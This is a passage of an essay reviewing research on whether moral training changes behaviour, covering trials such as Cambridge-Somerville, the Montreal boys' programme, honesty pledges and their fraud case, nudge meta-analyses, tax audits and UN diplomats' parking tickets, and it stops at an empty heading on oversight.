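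These findings are compatible with Schwitzgebel and Rust's, because Blasi's studies compared people who differed a lot in their reasoning, whereas all professors reason fairly well. But intelligence or a stable home could improve both a child's reasoning and her conduct, so a correlation between the two doesn't show that lessons in reasoning would change her conduct.

Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer therefore ran a trial, published in 2020. They assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Each student read an article, could watch a related video, and took part in a 50-minute discussion. The researchers obtained 13,642 receipts from campus restaurants for 495 of the students. In the meat group, the share of purchases of at least $4.99 that contained meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent. In the charity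 group, it stayed at 52 per cent. In the meat group, 43 per cent of students said that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29 per cent in the charity group.

In a later study, the same researchers found a similar fall, from 51 to 42 per cent, though they compared those students with others who hadn't taken the classes. The results are impressive for such a short lesson, because the receipts record real purchases rather than what students say about themselves. However, the receipts don't cover meals off campus, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the article, the video or the discussion had made the difference. The discussion might have worked by showing students that their classmates had doubts about meat, which would fit Schwitzgebel's idea that people aim to match their peers.

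Moral stories can also affect what young children do, at least for a few minutes. In 2014 Kang Lee and colleagues gave children aged three to seven a chance to peek at a toy they had promised not to look at, read them a story, and then asked whether they had peeked. "Pinocchio" and "The Boy Who Cried Wolf" made no measurable difference, but children were more likely to confess after hearing how George Washington admitted to cutting the cherry tree. Lee and colleagues think this is because Washington's father praises him for telling the truth, while the other two stories only show liars getting into trouble.

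### What happens when the rewards stop?

Schools often train good conduct by rewarding it. Kohn (1997), in *How Not to Teach Values*, describes a Californian primary school where well-behaved classes earned "Bonus Bucks" towards an ice cream party. In Chicago he watched a teacher explain that children should say "please" because it makes them more likely to get what they want. Kohn thinks such methods can produce good behaviour for a while, but that it is unlikely to last or carry over to new situations, because the child has learned that the point of being good is to get something. He cites experiments in which children rewarded for helping were later less likely to help.

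In a 2008 study, the psychologists Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello found the same effect in toddlers of about 20 months. An adult kept dropping things and failing to reach them, and the toddlers often handed them back. Some toddlers got a small toy each time they helped, some got praise, and others got nothing. When the adult later needed help again and offered no rewards, the toddlers who had received toys helped about 53 per cent of the time, compared with about 81 per cent for those who had received praise and about 89 per cent for those who had received nothing.

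These percentages are rough because each group had only about a dozen toddlers. The toddlers might also have been disappointed that the toys had stopped coming, rather than less interested in helping. But a 2016 experiment with 96 three-year-olds found that rewards had a similar effect on sharing, and the researchers gave reasons to doubt that the children were only reacting to the loss of the rewards.

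Defenders of rewards reply, with good reason, that the effect depends on the reward and the task. In 1994 Judy Cameron and David Pierce analysed about a hundred experiments and concluded that rewards do not generally reduce people's interest in a task. They found a drop mainly when people expected a prize just for taking part, and praise tended to increase interest. Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan answered in 1999 with a larger analysis of 128 experiments. They found that expected prizes reduced how much people later chose to do the task, by about a third of a standard deviation. But they agreed that praise tended to increase interest, at least among college students, and they found the drop in tasks that people already enjoyed but not in dull ones.

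Toddlers like to help, so a reward can weaken a motive they already have. A boy who hates tidying up has no such motive, and a sticker might get him to do it often enough to form a habit. In schools, Kohn's criticism of rewards is therefore strongest for acts such as comforting a classmate, which many children would do without one.

Thomas Lickona, who later helped to design the Narnian Virtues programme, also replied to Kohn, arguing that the character education movement was more varied than Kohn suggested. Kohn's preferred alternative is the Child Development Project, a programme that tries to turn the whole school into a caring community and gives pupils a say in how their class works. But by his own account, the organisation that designed the programme also did the research on it, so it needs the same independent testing as Positive Action.

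### Which kinds of transfer has nobody tested?

Training has carried over best to situations that involved the same subject or feeling. Students who discussed meat bought less of it, and adults who practised compassion gave away more money. By contrast, in the most careful trial, exercises unrelated to anger did not make people less aggressive. Thorndike and Woodworth would have predicted roughly this, if an idea or a feeling can count as a shared element.

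Even the successful studies tested transfer only one step beyond the training. Nobody checked whether the students who gave up some meat also became more generous or more honest. The ReSource project measured several kinds of generosity, but not whether compassion makes people less likely to cheat. Kindness may even make it harder to tell someone a hurtful truth.

The most obvious way to test whether character education carries over to other settings would be to randomly assign schools to teach honesty in classwork for a year, then use Hartshorne and May's methods to test secretly whether the pupils were more honest about money, in games and at home. No well-known trial has done this.

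Woodworth and Thorndike also noted a possibility they had not tested in their own experiments, that practice in one skill might make a second skill faster to learn even if it brought no immediate improvement in that skill. Similarly, a child who has learned not to copy might be no more honest with money at first, yet need only one conversation to see that the same reason applies. To find out, researchers would have to teach honesty with money both to children who had learned not to copy and to children who had not, then compare how quickly each group learned it.

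## Do the effects of early training last into adult life?

Few trials of character training run long enough to answer this. *The Impact of Childhood Social Skills* (Algan, Beasley and colleagues, 2022) cites a meta-analysis of 213 school programmes, only 15 per cent of which had a follow-up longer than six months. However, a few research teams have followed children for decades. The first of these long studies found that years of careful, friendly attention seemed to have harmed the children.

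### The Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study

Richard Cabot, a physician who also taught social ethics at Harvard, thought reformatories came too late. He had read a study of a Massachusetts reformatory in which 80 per cent of the men offended again. In 1935 he founded a project in Cambridge and Somerville, two towns next to Boston, to reach boys before they got into trouble. Each boy would have an adult friend who set him a good example, which the organisers called "directed friendship".

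They soon described their aim as character development, and hoped that what a boy learned in one situation would carry over to others. One of the project's directors, quoted in *Cohort Profile* (Welsh, Zane and colleagues, 2022), explained that it wasn't enough to stop a boy called Joe from stealing a particular bike, because there would be other bikes.

The staff chose 650 boys aged 5 to 13, mostly on the advice of local schools. About half were "difficult" and half "average", so that taking part would not mark a boy out as bad. Psychologists rated every boy on 142 characteristics, including health, aggressiveness and home life, and paired each with the boy most like him. A coin toss decided which of the two got a counsellor. In 1942 wartime shortages forced the project to drop some boys and their partners, leaving 253 pairs.

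The counsellors worked with each boy for five and a half years on average and visited about twice a month. They took the boys on trips, tutored them in reading and arithmetic, encouraged them to go to church and summer camp, and advised their families. The other boys got no special help. The project ended in 1945, and researchers have since gone back to the records several times.

| Follow-up | Measure | Boys with a counsellor | Boys without |
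|---|---|---|---|
| 1948 (325 pairs) | Had appeared in court | 96 | 92 |
| 1948 (325 pairs) | Total charges | 264 | 216 |
| 1956 (253 pairs) | Convicted of a serious crime | 107 | 95 |
| 1956 (253 pairs) | Total convictions | 315 | 344 |
| 2016–2018 (253 pairs) | Died before the age of 40 | 18 | 14 |

Chance could easily have produced any of these differences. In the most encouraging early result, 8 of the counselled boys had gone to institutions for older offenders by 1948, compared with 15 of the others, but these numbers are very small.

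The criminologist Joan McCord traced the men again in the 1970s, when they were in their forties and early fifties. Her paper *A Thirty-Year Follow-up of Treatment Effects* (1978) reported that those who had had counsellors were doing worse than those who had not. Among men who had committed a crime, the counselled men were more likely to have committed another. The counselled men also had more symptoms of alcoholism and mental illness, more stress-related illness such as high blood pressure, and less prestigious jobs, and more of them had died before 35. Yet the men's own accounts of the programme suggested that it had helped them.

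### How strong is the evidence of harm?

The result about repeat crime is weaker than it looks, because it leaves out the men who had never offended. The coin toss made the two full groups comparable, but not necessarily the offenders within them. For example, if counselling had kept the men who would have been the mildest offenders from ever committing a crime, the remaining offenders in that group would have been more hardened on average, making the programme look harmful even though it had prevented some crime.

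The groups may also have been slightly unequal from the start. Gottfredson, cited in a note by Welsh and colleagues, found that the boys without counsellors had a small advantage on 19 of 20 characteristics. For instance, only the father was absent from 31 per cent of the counselled boys' homes, compared with 23 per cent of the other boys' homes.

By the end of 2017 at least 446 of the 506 men had died, so researchers could check the finding about early death. Welsh, Zane and colleagues (2019), in *Association of a Crime Prevention Program for Boys With Mortality 72 Years*, found no significant difference in how long the two groups had lived. They conclude that the harm seen in middle age had not persisted. But early deaths can't be reversed, so a real excess of them can't fade away. More probably the early difference was small and partly due to chance. The new results don't rule out harm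 either. The estimated risk of dying at any given age was 18 per cent higher for the counselled men, and the data are compatible with anything from 2 per cent lower to 41 per cent higher.

The evidence therefore suggests, but does not prove, that the counselling did harm. There is stronger evidence that it did little lasting good, since no follow-up has found a reliable benefit from more than five years of personal attention.

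### Why might friendly attention have made boys worse?

McCord tested several explanations and at first found some support for the idea that the boys had come to count on help that stopped when the programme did, and were disappointed by later life. Other writers have suggested that the counsellors taught middle-class values that didn't fit the boys' lives.

McCord later favoured a different explanation. Much of the harm seemed to fall on boys the counsellors had sent to summer camp, where they spent long, loosely supervised hours with other boys and could win admiration by describing or repeating their misdeeds. Criminologists call this deviancy training. It is the kind of habituation Aristotle warned about, in which a learner practises the wrong acts and his companions reward them. *The Longitudinal-Experimental Design and the Development and Prevention of Criminal Offending* (Welsh, 2025)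 also reports support for deviancy training as a cause of the harm.

The counsellors decided who went to camp, which weakens this explanation. They may have picked the boys who worried them most, and those boys might have done badly anyway. Comparing each camper with his matched partner only partly solves the problem, because the psychologists matched the pairs before the programme began, and the counsellors later learned things about their own boys that nobody knew about the partners. If the explanation is right, though, the friendships with adults may have been harmless, and the mistake was to put the boys together.

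### Fourteen hours of training in Montreal

For a later programme in Montreal, kindergarten teachers in poor districts rated the behaviour of their male pupils in 1984. Researchers picked the 250 most disruptive boys from a sample of 1,037 and offered training to 69 of them, chosen by drawing names from a box. The boys were trained between the ages of seven and nine, in groups of four to seven. Each group included only one or two boys from the trial, and the rest were pupils whom teachers considered especially kind and cooperative.

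The plan was for 19 weekly sessions of 45 minutes, or about 14 hours over two years. In the first year the boys practised skills such as inviting another child to play, paying a compliment and asking "why". The second year was about self-control. In one session the instructor pretended to be the first player caught in a game of tag. He noticed his fists clenching, worked out what had upset him, chose a response such as counting to ten or walking away, and praised himself for doing it. The boys then acted out similar scenes and practised at home. There was also training for parents and teachers, but only half the teachers took part and the parents' behaviour didn't change.

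Algan and colleagues followed the boys through school records, police records and tax returns up to age 39. The table shows some of their results. The last column shows how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed.

| Outcome | Offered training | Not offered training | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of aggression, ages 14–17 (standard deviations) | 0.17 | −0.01 | 0.04 |
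| Trust in others, ages 14–17 (standard deviations) | 0.14 | −0.04 | 0.04 |
| Altruism, ages 14–17 (standard deviations) | −0.04 | 0.00 | 0.74 |
| Finished secondary school | 45% | 31% | 0.05 |
| Crimes on record by 24 (average) | 1.13 | 2.15 | 0.17 |
| Yearly earnings, ages 20–39 (Canadian dollars) | 34,459 | 28,752 | 0.08 |
| Ever married by 39 | 32% | 18% | 0.01 |

These are impressive results for so little training, and the tax records don't rely on self-assessment. Algan and colleagues estimate that each dollar spent produced about $11 in benefits. But with only 69 boys in the trained group, the sizes of the effects are very uncertain. The data are consistent with the trained men earning anywhere from about $800 a year less than the others to $12,000 more. Algan and colleagues also say the training reduced crime, but a difference of one crime per person could easily be due to chance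 in a group this small.

The boys became less aggressive and more trusting but no more altruistic. As adults they were more likely to belong to a club or other social group, but they didn't clearly volunteer more, and an apparent rise in their gifts to charity didn't hold up under further checks. These results fit what the sessions taught. Counting to ten helps an angry boy act against his anger, so it trains something close to continence, but it gives him no new reason to care about other people.

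### The Good Behavior Game and Perry Preschool

The Good Behavior Game, a classroom method that researchers tested in Baltimore from 1985, also aimed to reduce disruptive behaviour but involved the whole class. The teacher divides the pupils into teams and gives a team a mark whenever a member breaks a rule, for example by talking out of turn or leaving their seat. Every team with no more than a few marks wins a small prize. As in Soviet classrooms, pupils have a reason to restrain each other, but here all the teams can win. Over the year the teacher makes the games longer, stops announcing them and delays the prizes, so that the children get used to behaving well without an immediate reward.

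The trial covered about 1,200 first-graders in 41 classes, some of which played the game for two years. Sheppard Kellam and colleagues reported in 2008 on the same pupils at ages 19 to 21. About 19 per cent of the young men from the game classes had at some time had a drug abuse or dependence disorder, compared with 38 per cent of those from ordinary classes. The benefit was greatest for those who had been most aggressive at six, and the young women showed no clear difference. The researchers assigned whole classes, and fewer than a dozen classes played the game, so a few unusually good teachers could have influenced the result. When the same teachers used the game with the next year's pupils, with less support from the researchers, most of the effects were smaller.

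The most famous of these trials, the Perry Preschool Project in Ypsilanti, Michigan, randomly assigned 123 poor Black children with low IQ scores to a preschool (58 children) or a comparison group (65) in the 1960s. Most of the preschool children attended on weekday mornings for two school years from the age of three, and a teacher visited each home weekly. At preschool, the children planned an activity, carried it out and then talked about it with the others. The project wasn't designed as moral training, but at 40, 36 per cent of those who had attended had been arrested five or more times, compared with 55 per cent of the comparison group, and they also earned more.

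The preschool had raised the children's IQ scores at first, but most of that gain disappeared within a few years. The economist James Heckman therefore looked for something else that could have carried the benefit into adult life. In 2013 he, Rodrigo Pinto and Peter Savelyev used teachers' ratings of the children at seven to nine to divide the adult effects into parts. The calculation, called mediation analysis, works like this:

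effect through a skill = (effect of the programme on the skill) × (effect of the skill on the adult outcome)

Heckman and his colleagues found that less aggression and rule-breaking in childhood explained a substantial share of a preschool's effect on later crime, and that motivation at school explained part of the benefit for girls. To see how such a share is calculated, suppose a preschool reduces rule-breaking by 0.4 standard deviations, and each standard deviation less rule-breaking means one fewer arrest in later life. Better childhood behaviour then prevents 0.4 arrests per person. If the preschool prevents one arrest per person in all, better behaviour accounts for 40 per cent of the effect.

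The lottery supports only the first number in the formula, the preschool's effect on children's behaviour. Calmness itself was not randomly assigned. Calm children may also have calmer parents or safer streets, which could keep them out of prison regardless of their own dispositions. Heckman and his colleagues adjusted for the differences they could measure, but with 123 children they couldn't test all their assumptions.

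### A mentor for a year

Neither the Montreal nor the Perry study found that training made children more generous, but a German trial measured generosity directly. The programme, Balu und Du ("Baloo and You"), pairs a primary school child with a volunteer, usually a university student, who spends an afternoon a week with the child for up to a year. They might visit a zoo, make something or talk. In *The Formation of Prosociality* (2018), Kosse, Deckers and colleagues randomly offered a mentor to 212 of 590 children in Bonn and Cologne. All the children came from families with a low income, little education or a single parent.

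The researchers combined three measures into one score. To measure altruism, they asked the children to divide paper stars, which could later be exchanged for toys, between themselves and a child they would never meet. The children also answered questions about trusting other people, and their mothers rated how considerate they were. After the year of mentoring, the children who had been offered a mentor scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than the rest, which closed the gap with children from better-off families. The effect was still present two years after the mentoring ended.

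According to CrimeSolutions, the US Department of Justice's registry of programmes, 18 per cent of the children offered a mentor never got one because there weren't enough volunteers. If the offer did nothing for those children, the average effect on the others was about 0.33. The registry also reports that about 30 per cent of both groups had dropped out by the two-year follow-up. Mothers' ratings are weaker evidence, since a mother knew whether her child had a mentor and may have been grateful for one. The star game is less open to this bias, though a child may share more when an adult is sitting beside her.

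Using mediation analysis, Kosse and colleagues also attribute roughly 40 per cent of the effect to the child's contact with a very prosocial adult and another 20 per cent to more time spent in conversation and shared activities. Cabot had hoped his counsellors would influence children in this way. The German mentors met their children one at a time, and nobody sent the children to camp together, which fits McCord's explanation of what went wrong in Massachusetts. But Kosse and colleagues followed the children's generosity for only two years, while McCord found the harmful effects of the Massachusetts programme after thirty.

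### What Nazi schooling left behind

Governments can train many more children than researchers can in a trial, and for far longer. In a 2015 paper, the economists Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth looked for lasting effects of Nazi education in surveys from 1996 and 2006, in which about 5,300 Germans had answered questions about Jews. They counted people who gave extreme answers to a whole set of questions as committed antisemites. Such people were two to three times as common among Germans who had grown up under the Nazi regime as in the population as a whole.

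Among people born in the 1930s, Voigtländer and Voth found the largest increases in antisemitism in districts where people had voted for antisemitic parties before 1914. This generation lived through the war and differs from later ones in many other ways, but the war alone wouldn't explain that pattern. Indoctrination seems to have worked best where parents and neighbours already agreed with it. The comparison can't separate the effects of lessons from those of the Hitler Youth, propaganda and conversation at home.

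These results concern attitudes, which don't show whether a person ever harmed anyone. Most people who grew up under the Nazi regime also didn't give the extreme antisemitic answers. But if some of the difference in attitudes was due to schooling, values taught at school can last for more than fifty years, even after the government that promoted them has fallen and its successor has condemned them. The fact that a moral education has lasting effects therefore doesn't by itself count in its favour.

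### Can adults change?

Adult personality also responds to training. Brent Roberts and colleagues combined 207 studies in 2017 and found that people's traits changed by an average of 0.37 standard deviations during treatments that lasted about 24 weeks. Most of the treatments were psychotherapy or medication. Most clearly, people became less anxious and more emotionally stable. Conscientiousness and agreeableness, which are closer to moral character, changed less.

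Mirjam Stieger and colleagues published a trial in 2021 with 1,523 adults who each chose a trait to change. A phone app coached them for three months with reminders, small tasks and feedback. People who wanted more of a trait rated themselves about half a standard deviation higher afterwards, and their friends, relatives and partners reported an increase of about 0.35 standard deviations. Both changes were still there three months later. People who wanted less of a trait also reported success, but the people who knew them reported no significant change. The volunteers wanted to change, so the results may not apply to people whose employer or judge sends them on a course.

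Military service is a more forceful kind of training, and many people expect it to build character. When Germany still had conscription, young men could do civilian service instead, often in hospitals or care homes. In 2012 Joshua Jackson and colleagues compared the two groups and found that the men who had done military service were slightly less agreeable (less warm and cooperative) afterwards. The difference remained five years later, after they had gone on to university or work. The men who chose military service were less agreeable to begin with. The researchers allowed for this as well as they could, but it could still explain some of the difference. Looking after patients may also have made the other men kinder.

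### A changed person or a changed path?

Suppose one of the Montreal boys learns at eight to walk away from fights. As a result, he doesn't repeat a year, stays with calmer classmates, finishes school, finds a steady job and marries. At 39 he has no criminal record. He may be more self-controlled than he would otherwise have been, or he may have the same temper as before and live among people who rarely provoke it. A government trying to reduce crime would count either outcome as a success, but only the first is a lasting change of character.

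The order of events in Montreal suggests that the training first changed the boys' behaviour, which may then have helped them at school. The trained boys were already less aggressive at 10 to 13, when their marks and progress through school were no better than the other boys'. Their school results improved later. It is less clear what kept them doing better. By 14 to 17 their advantage in paying attention had almost disappeared, although their schoolwork was now improving, which suggests that an early gain can continue to help after the skill behind it has faded. In the German mentoring trial, children who had been offered a mentor were 10 percentage points more likely, six years after the first interviews, to be in the type of secondary school that leads to university. Any later difference in their conduct could therefore be due to the kindness they learned at eight or to the school they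 were attending at fifteen.

Comparing trained and untrained men who ended up on the same path, such as those with a diploma, is a poor way to check whether the training had a lasting effect. An untrained boy who finished school did so without help, and was probably more self-controlled than most from the start. The trained graduates would include some weaker pupils who finished only because of the programme. The two groups of graduates might therefore look the same even if the training had permanently improved every boy.

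Better evidence comes from people who keep a disposition after their surroundings stop supporting it. The German recruits returned to civilian life alongside men who had done civilian service, and the difference between them remained. Germans who had learned antisemitism as children kept it through decades under governments that taught the opposite. Neither case is conclusive, since former soldiers may keep their army friends and people of the same age can confirm each other's prejudices. But it is hard to explain these lasting attitudes by saying that early training led people into circumstances that supported them, because their later circumstances generally didn't.

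Researchers could separate the two explanations more directly with a second lottery. They would take young men from the trained and untrained groups of an old trial and randomly offer apprenticeships to some in each group. If the childhood training worked only by leading boys to steady jobs, the apprenticeship should help the untrained men catch up. If the training changed their dispositions, trained and untrained men should still differ when both are offered apprenticeships.

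Researchers could also put all the men in the same unfamiliar situation and watch what they did. They might pay each man slightly too much for an interview, or have a stranger insult him in the waiting room. If the trained men behaved differently from the others, that would show that the men themselves still differed, whatever their jobs and marriages, but not whether the training or the years of steady work had caused the difference. To find that out, researchers would have needed to run similar tests in childhood, before the men's lives diverged. Nobody is known to have done this with the men from Montreal, who are now in their late forties.

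## Does changing the situation work better than changing the person?

If the Montreal boys did well mainly because they ended up among calm classmates and in steady jobs, it may be simpler to improve people's surroundings than to change their characters. Harman drew a similar lesson from the bystander and obedience experiments. But showing that situations affect behaviour doesn't identify a change that reliably makes people behave better. We should test any such change as we would a course in honesty, by checking whether it improves behaviour relative to a comparison group, and whether the improvement lasts, carries over to other situations and holds up under pressure.

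### Can a reminder stop people cheating?

In 2008 Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely reported that a two-minute reminder of morality could stop people cheating. They asked some of their 229 participants to recall the Ten Commandments and the rest to recall ten books from high school. Each participant then got 20 grids of numbers and tried to find the numbers in each grid that added up to 10. Two participants, picked at random, would get $10 for every grid they had solved. Some participants handed in their grids, so the researchers could check them. The others kept their grids and only wrote down how many they had solved.

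| Average number of grids solved | After recalling books | After recalling the Commandments |
|---|---|---|
| Could not cheat | 3.06 | 3.12 |
| Could cheat | 4.22 | 2.77 |

The people who had thought about books seemed to cheat by about one grid each, and those who had thought about the Commandments didn't seem to cheat at all.

In *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)*, Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment in 25 laboratories, using a procedure the original researchers had approved. Their main analysis covered 4,674 students in 19 laboratories. Among those who could cheat, the students who had recalled the Commandments claimed 0.11 *more* grids than the others. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.09 fewer to 0.31 more, so the data are very hard to reconcile with the original reduction of 1.45. The reminder also didn't clearly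 work better in laboratories with more religious students.

There was hardly any cheating in the replication for a reminder to prevent. Students who had recalled books claimed only 0.15 more grids when they could cheat than when they couldn't, compared with 1.16 in the original experiment. We can therefore learn little from the replication about people under strong temptation. The original claim is still unsupported, though, because nobody has shown that this reminder works where people do cheat a lot. In 2024 the journal attached an expression of concern to the 2008 paper because of doubts about "the replicability of the results", according to Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke’s Dan Ariely retracted* (2026).

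### Signing before or after

Mazar and Ariely also wrote a 2012 paper on honesty pledges with three others. People usually sign a tax or insurance form at the end, after filling in the figures. The paper claimed that they are more honest if they sign at the top. In its first experiment, with 101 participants, 37 per cent of those who signed first overstated how many puzzles they had solved, against 79 per cent of those who signed last. In a field study of 13,488 car insurance customers, those who signed first reported driving about 10 per cent more miles. This looked like greater honesty because customers have a reason to understate their mileage.

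Governments around the world tried to put the idea into practice. The five original authors and two colleagues then tested it again in *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020). They ran six studies with a total of 5,794 participants, including a direct repeat of the first experiment with 1,235. The position of the signature made no measurable difference in any of the six. The researchers also rechecked the insurance data and found that the two groups' odometer readings had differed by about 15,000 miles before the study began. With so many customers, random assignment would almost never produce such a gap.

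In 2021 Uri Simonsohn, Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson, who write a blog about research reliability, published evidence that the insurance data were fabricated. The journal withdrew the paper that September and cited their evidence in *Retraction for Shu et al., Signing at the beginning makes ethics salient* (2021). In *Data Falsificada (Part 1)* (2023), Simonsohn and colleagues argued that somebody else had tampered with data from the first experiment. Eight rows in its spreadsheet were duplicated or out of order, and traces in the file suggested that someone had moved several of them from one group to another by hand. Those eight rows showed a very large effect in the predicted direction.

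Kristal and colleagues compared signing early with signing late, but did not address whether a pledge is better than none. Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty*. They tried 21 oaths on 21,506 British and American participants, who then played an online game where they could gain money by evading tax. Ten of the oaths raised honest payment by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, far more than chance would produce. The best one nearly halved evasion, according to Aarhus University's *Can honesty oaths curb dishonesty?*, although neither experts nor laypeople predicted which it would be.

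These participants took the oath just before the game, like the pupils at the school that has them recite a pledge before every test. The result passes the comparison test but doesn't show whether the other three would be passed. An oath is also an odd example of changing the situation instead of the person, because it can only influence people who already care about keeping their word.

### Do nudges work on average?

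A nudge changes how a choice is presented without removing any options or changing their cost much. Making salad the default side dish would count as a nudge, unlike taxing chips. In 2022 Stephanie Mertens and colleagues combined 447 effects of nudges from 212 publications and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations, well above the 0.24 that Brown and colleagues found for character education.

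However, Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Maier et al., Szaszi et al., and Bakdash and Marusich*, themselves describe the 0.43 as uncorrected for publication bias. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the same data with a method that averages several ways of correcting for unpublished failures:

| Nudges | Uncorrected average | Corrected average | Corrected, using only each study's most precise result |
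|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Giving people information | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Changing how the options are arranged | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Nudges towards helping others | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.05 |

The last row matters most, because helping others is closer to good character than choosing a salad is. The average for character education stayed above zero after correction. Nudges no longer appear to have an advantage, but the two teams used different methods, so the comparison doesn't prove that lessons work better.

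The dispute has continued because some nudges could work even if the average effect is near zero, as Maier and colleagues said themselves. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) goes further and argues that the near-zero average depends on the correction's assumption that the true effects of different nudges follow a symmetrical bell curve. Because 91 per cent of the published estimates are positive, that assumption implies that many nudges backfired and nobody published the results. But the published results would look much the same if most nudges had tiny positive effects and a few had large ones, and then far fewer failures would be missing. Using a method that doesn't assume a bell curve, the article estimates an average effect of 0.37 among the positive results, though anything from 0.14 to 0.60 would fit.

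The criticism of the bell curve is sound, but the 0.37 is of limited use to somebody choosing a nudge, who can't know beforehand that it will have a positive result. Almost any kind of treatment looks good if we leave out the cases where it did harm. Replication Index also shows that some of the individual figures are strange. The largest effect, 3.08, comes from a cafeteria that served bigger portions on some days. Most people finished their main course, so the amounts they ate hardly varied, and dividing by that small variation produced a very large effect. When researchers counted calories for the whole meal, the effect was about 0.8.

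A later analysis, *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change* (Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues, 2026), covers behaviour that takes some effort, such as saving energy. It reanalysed 144 effects of attempts to make households greener without paying or forcing them. The average benefit was 0.09 before correction for bias and zero after it, though an alternative correction was inconclusive. In the largest studies, which are least prone to this bias, the uncorrected benefit was only about 0.03. An effect that small can still be worth having if the intervention costs almost nothing and reaches millions of people, but it is too small to justify giving up on moral education.

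### Audits in Denmark

Stronger changes to a situation alter what people stand to gain or lose. In 2011, the economist Henrik Kleven and colleagues published an experiment with more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of them without warning and did not audit the other half. The next year, it sent some taxpayers a letter saying that it would certainly audit them, sent others a letter saying that it would audit half of the people who received it, and sent others no letter.

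The audits showed that honesty depended heavily on whether someone else had reported the income. Danish employers and banks report wages and interest directly to the tax authority, and people concealed only about 0.3 per cent of such income. They concealed roughly 40 per cent of income that nobody else reported, such as earnings from self-employment. Danes looked very honest overall because third parties reported about 95 per cent of all income.

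Nobody randomly assigned people to the two kinds of income, and someone who wants to cheat may prefer to be self-employed. But the randomized parts of the experiment support the same conclusion. People who had been audited declared more self-reported income the following year, and so did people who got a letter, especially if it said an audit was certain. The kind of income a person had also predicted evasion much better than personal facts such as sex, marital status or church membership. These facts are poor measures of character, so the result doesn't show that character made no difference.

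### Audits in Indonesia

In 2003 and 2004, the economist Benjamin Olken tested audits in Java, where corruption was common, in 608 villages that were about to build roads with money from a national programme. Normally a village had about a 4 per cent chance of a government audit. Olken arranged for randomly chosen villages to learn, before building began, that auditors would certainly come and would read out their findings at a village meeting.

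To measure theft, he sent engineers to dig samples from the finished roads and work out how much rock, sand and gravel each road contained. He combined this with local prices and wages to estimate what each road had cost, and compared the estimate with the village's accounts. About 28 per cent of the spending was missing in villages with the usual chance of an audit, compared with about 19 per cent in villages certain of an audit.

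This is a large effect for such a simple change, and it concerns real money that people had tried to hide. But even when an audit was certain, more than two thirds of the usual amount still went missing. Auditors can spot irregular paperwork more easily than a road built with too little gravel, and a bad report doesn't always lead to punishment. Olken also found that project leaders in the audited villages gave more of the paid work to their own relatives. They seem to have replaced some of the theft with favours that were harder to call a crime. On the transfer test, this is worse than no effect, because preventing one kind of misconduct increased another.

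Olken also encouraged villagers in some places to attend the meetings where officials accounted for the money. On average, this made little difference to the total amount missing. Monitoring by neighbours is evidently not enough when they don't know how much gravel a road needs or are reluctant to accuse a powerful family.

### What did the diplomats do when nobody could fine them?

The economists Raymond Fisman and Edward Miguel found a way to study the effects of character and enforcement on the same people. Until late 2002, diplomatic immunity let United Nations diplomats park illegally in New York and ignore the fines. In five years they ran up more than 150,000 unpaid tickets, worth about $18 million.

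Some countries' diplomats abused this far more than others. Egypt's averaged about 140 unpaid tickets each a year and Chad's about 125, while those from Norway, Sweden and Japan had none. In a 2007 paper, Fisman and Miguel compared these figures with surveys of how corrupt each country was at home. Diplomats from more corrupt countries had significantly more unpaid tickets, even after allowing for differences in national income. One exception was Kuwait, which had the worst record, with about 250 unpaid tickets per diplomat a year, although the surveys rated it as fairly clean.

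In October 2002 New York City gained the power to take away the diplomatic plates of cars with more than three unpaid tickets, and the American government could also deduct the fines from a country's aid. Unpaid tickets fell by almost 98 per cent, a far larger change than any character programme has produced. Egyptian and Kuwaiti diplomats went on to average less than one unpaid ticket each a year.

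Situationists and believers in character can both use this result to support their view, as a simplified example with invented figures helps to show. Suppose that under immunity, diplomats from one country collect 50 unpaid tickets each and diplomats from another collect 5, and that enforcement cuts both figures by 98 per cent.

| | Diplomats from a more corrupt country | Diplomats from a less corrupt country |
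|---|---|---|
| Immunity | 50 | 5 |
| Enforcement | 1 | 0.1 |

In these figures, conduct depends on both the person and the situation, though the first row or the first column alone shows only one of these. The first row compares two groups who face the same streets and penalties, and one group breaks the rules ten times as often as the other. The first column follows that group as enforcement begins, and its tickets fall from 50 per diplomat to 1. Enforcement prevents 49 tickets per diplomat in this group, and replacing the group with people like the second would have prevented 45.

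Such figures also leave it unclear whether character stops mattering once enforcement begins. The gap between the groups shrinks from 45 tickets to 0.9, so the city has little reason to care about it. But the first group still offends ten times as often as the second, so a difference between them remains, though enforcement has made it harder to see.

The real diplomats brought something from home, but it may not have been a personal disposition. The comparison is between countries, so it can't show that any particular diplomat was honest. A foreign ministry might order its staff to pay their fines and punish those who didn't, in which case the Norwegians were under enforcement from Oslo all along. The fall after 2002 was in unpaid tickets, so some diplomats may have kept parking illegally but started paying. The study also doesn't explain how the differences between countries arose. At most,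 it supports the idea that growing up and working in a country forms habits that people keep when they move abroad, which is closer to what Protagoras said about cities than to what any course has achieved.

Still, diplomatic immunity is about as good a test of character under pressure as one could design, since breaking the rules was convenient and safe. Many diplomats followed them anyway. Enforcement can't be tested this way, because it works by making violations inconvenient or risky.

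### Who runs the oversight?

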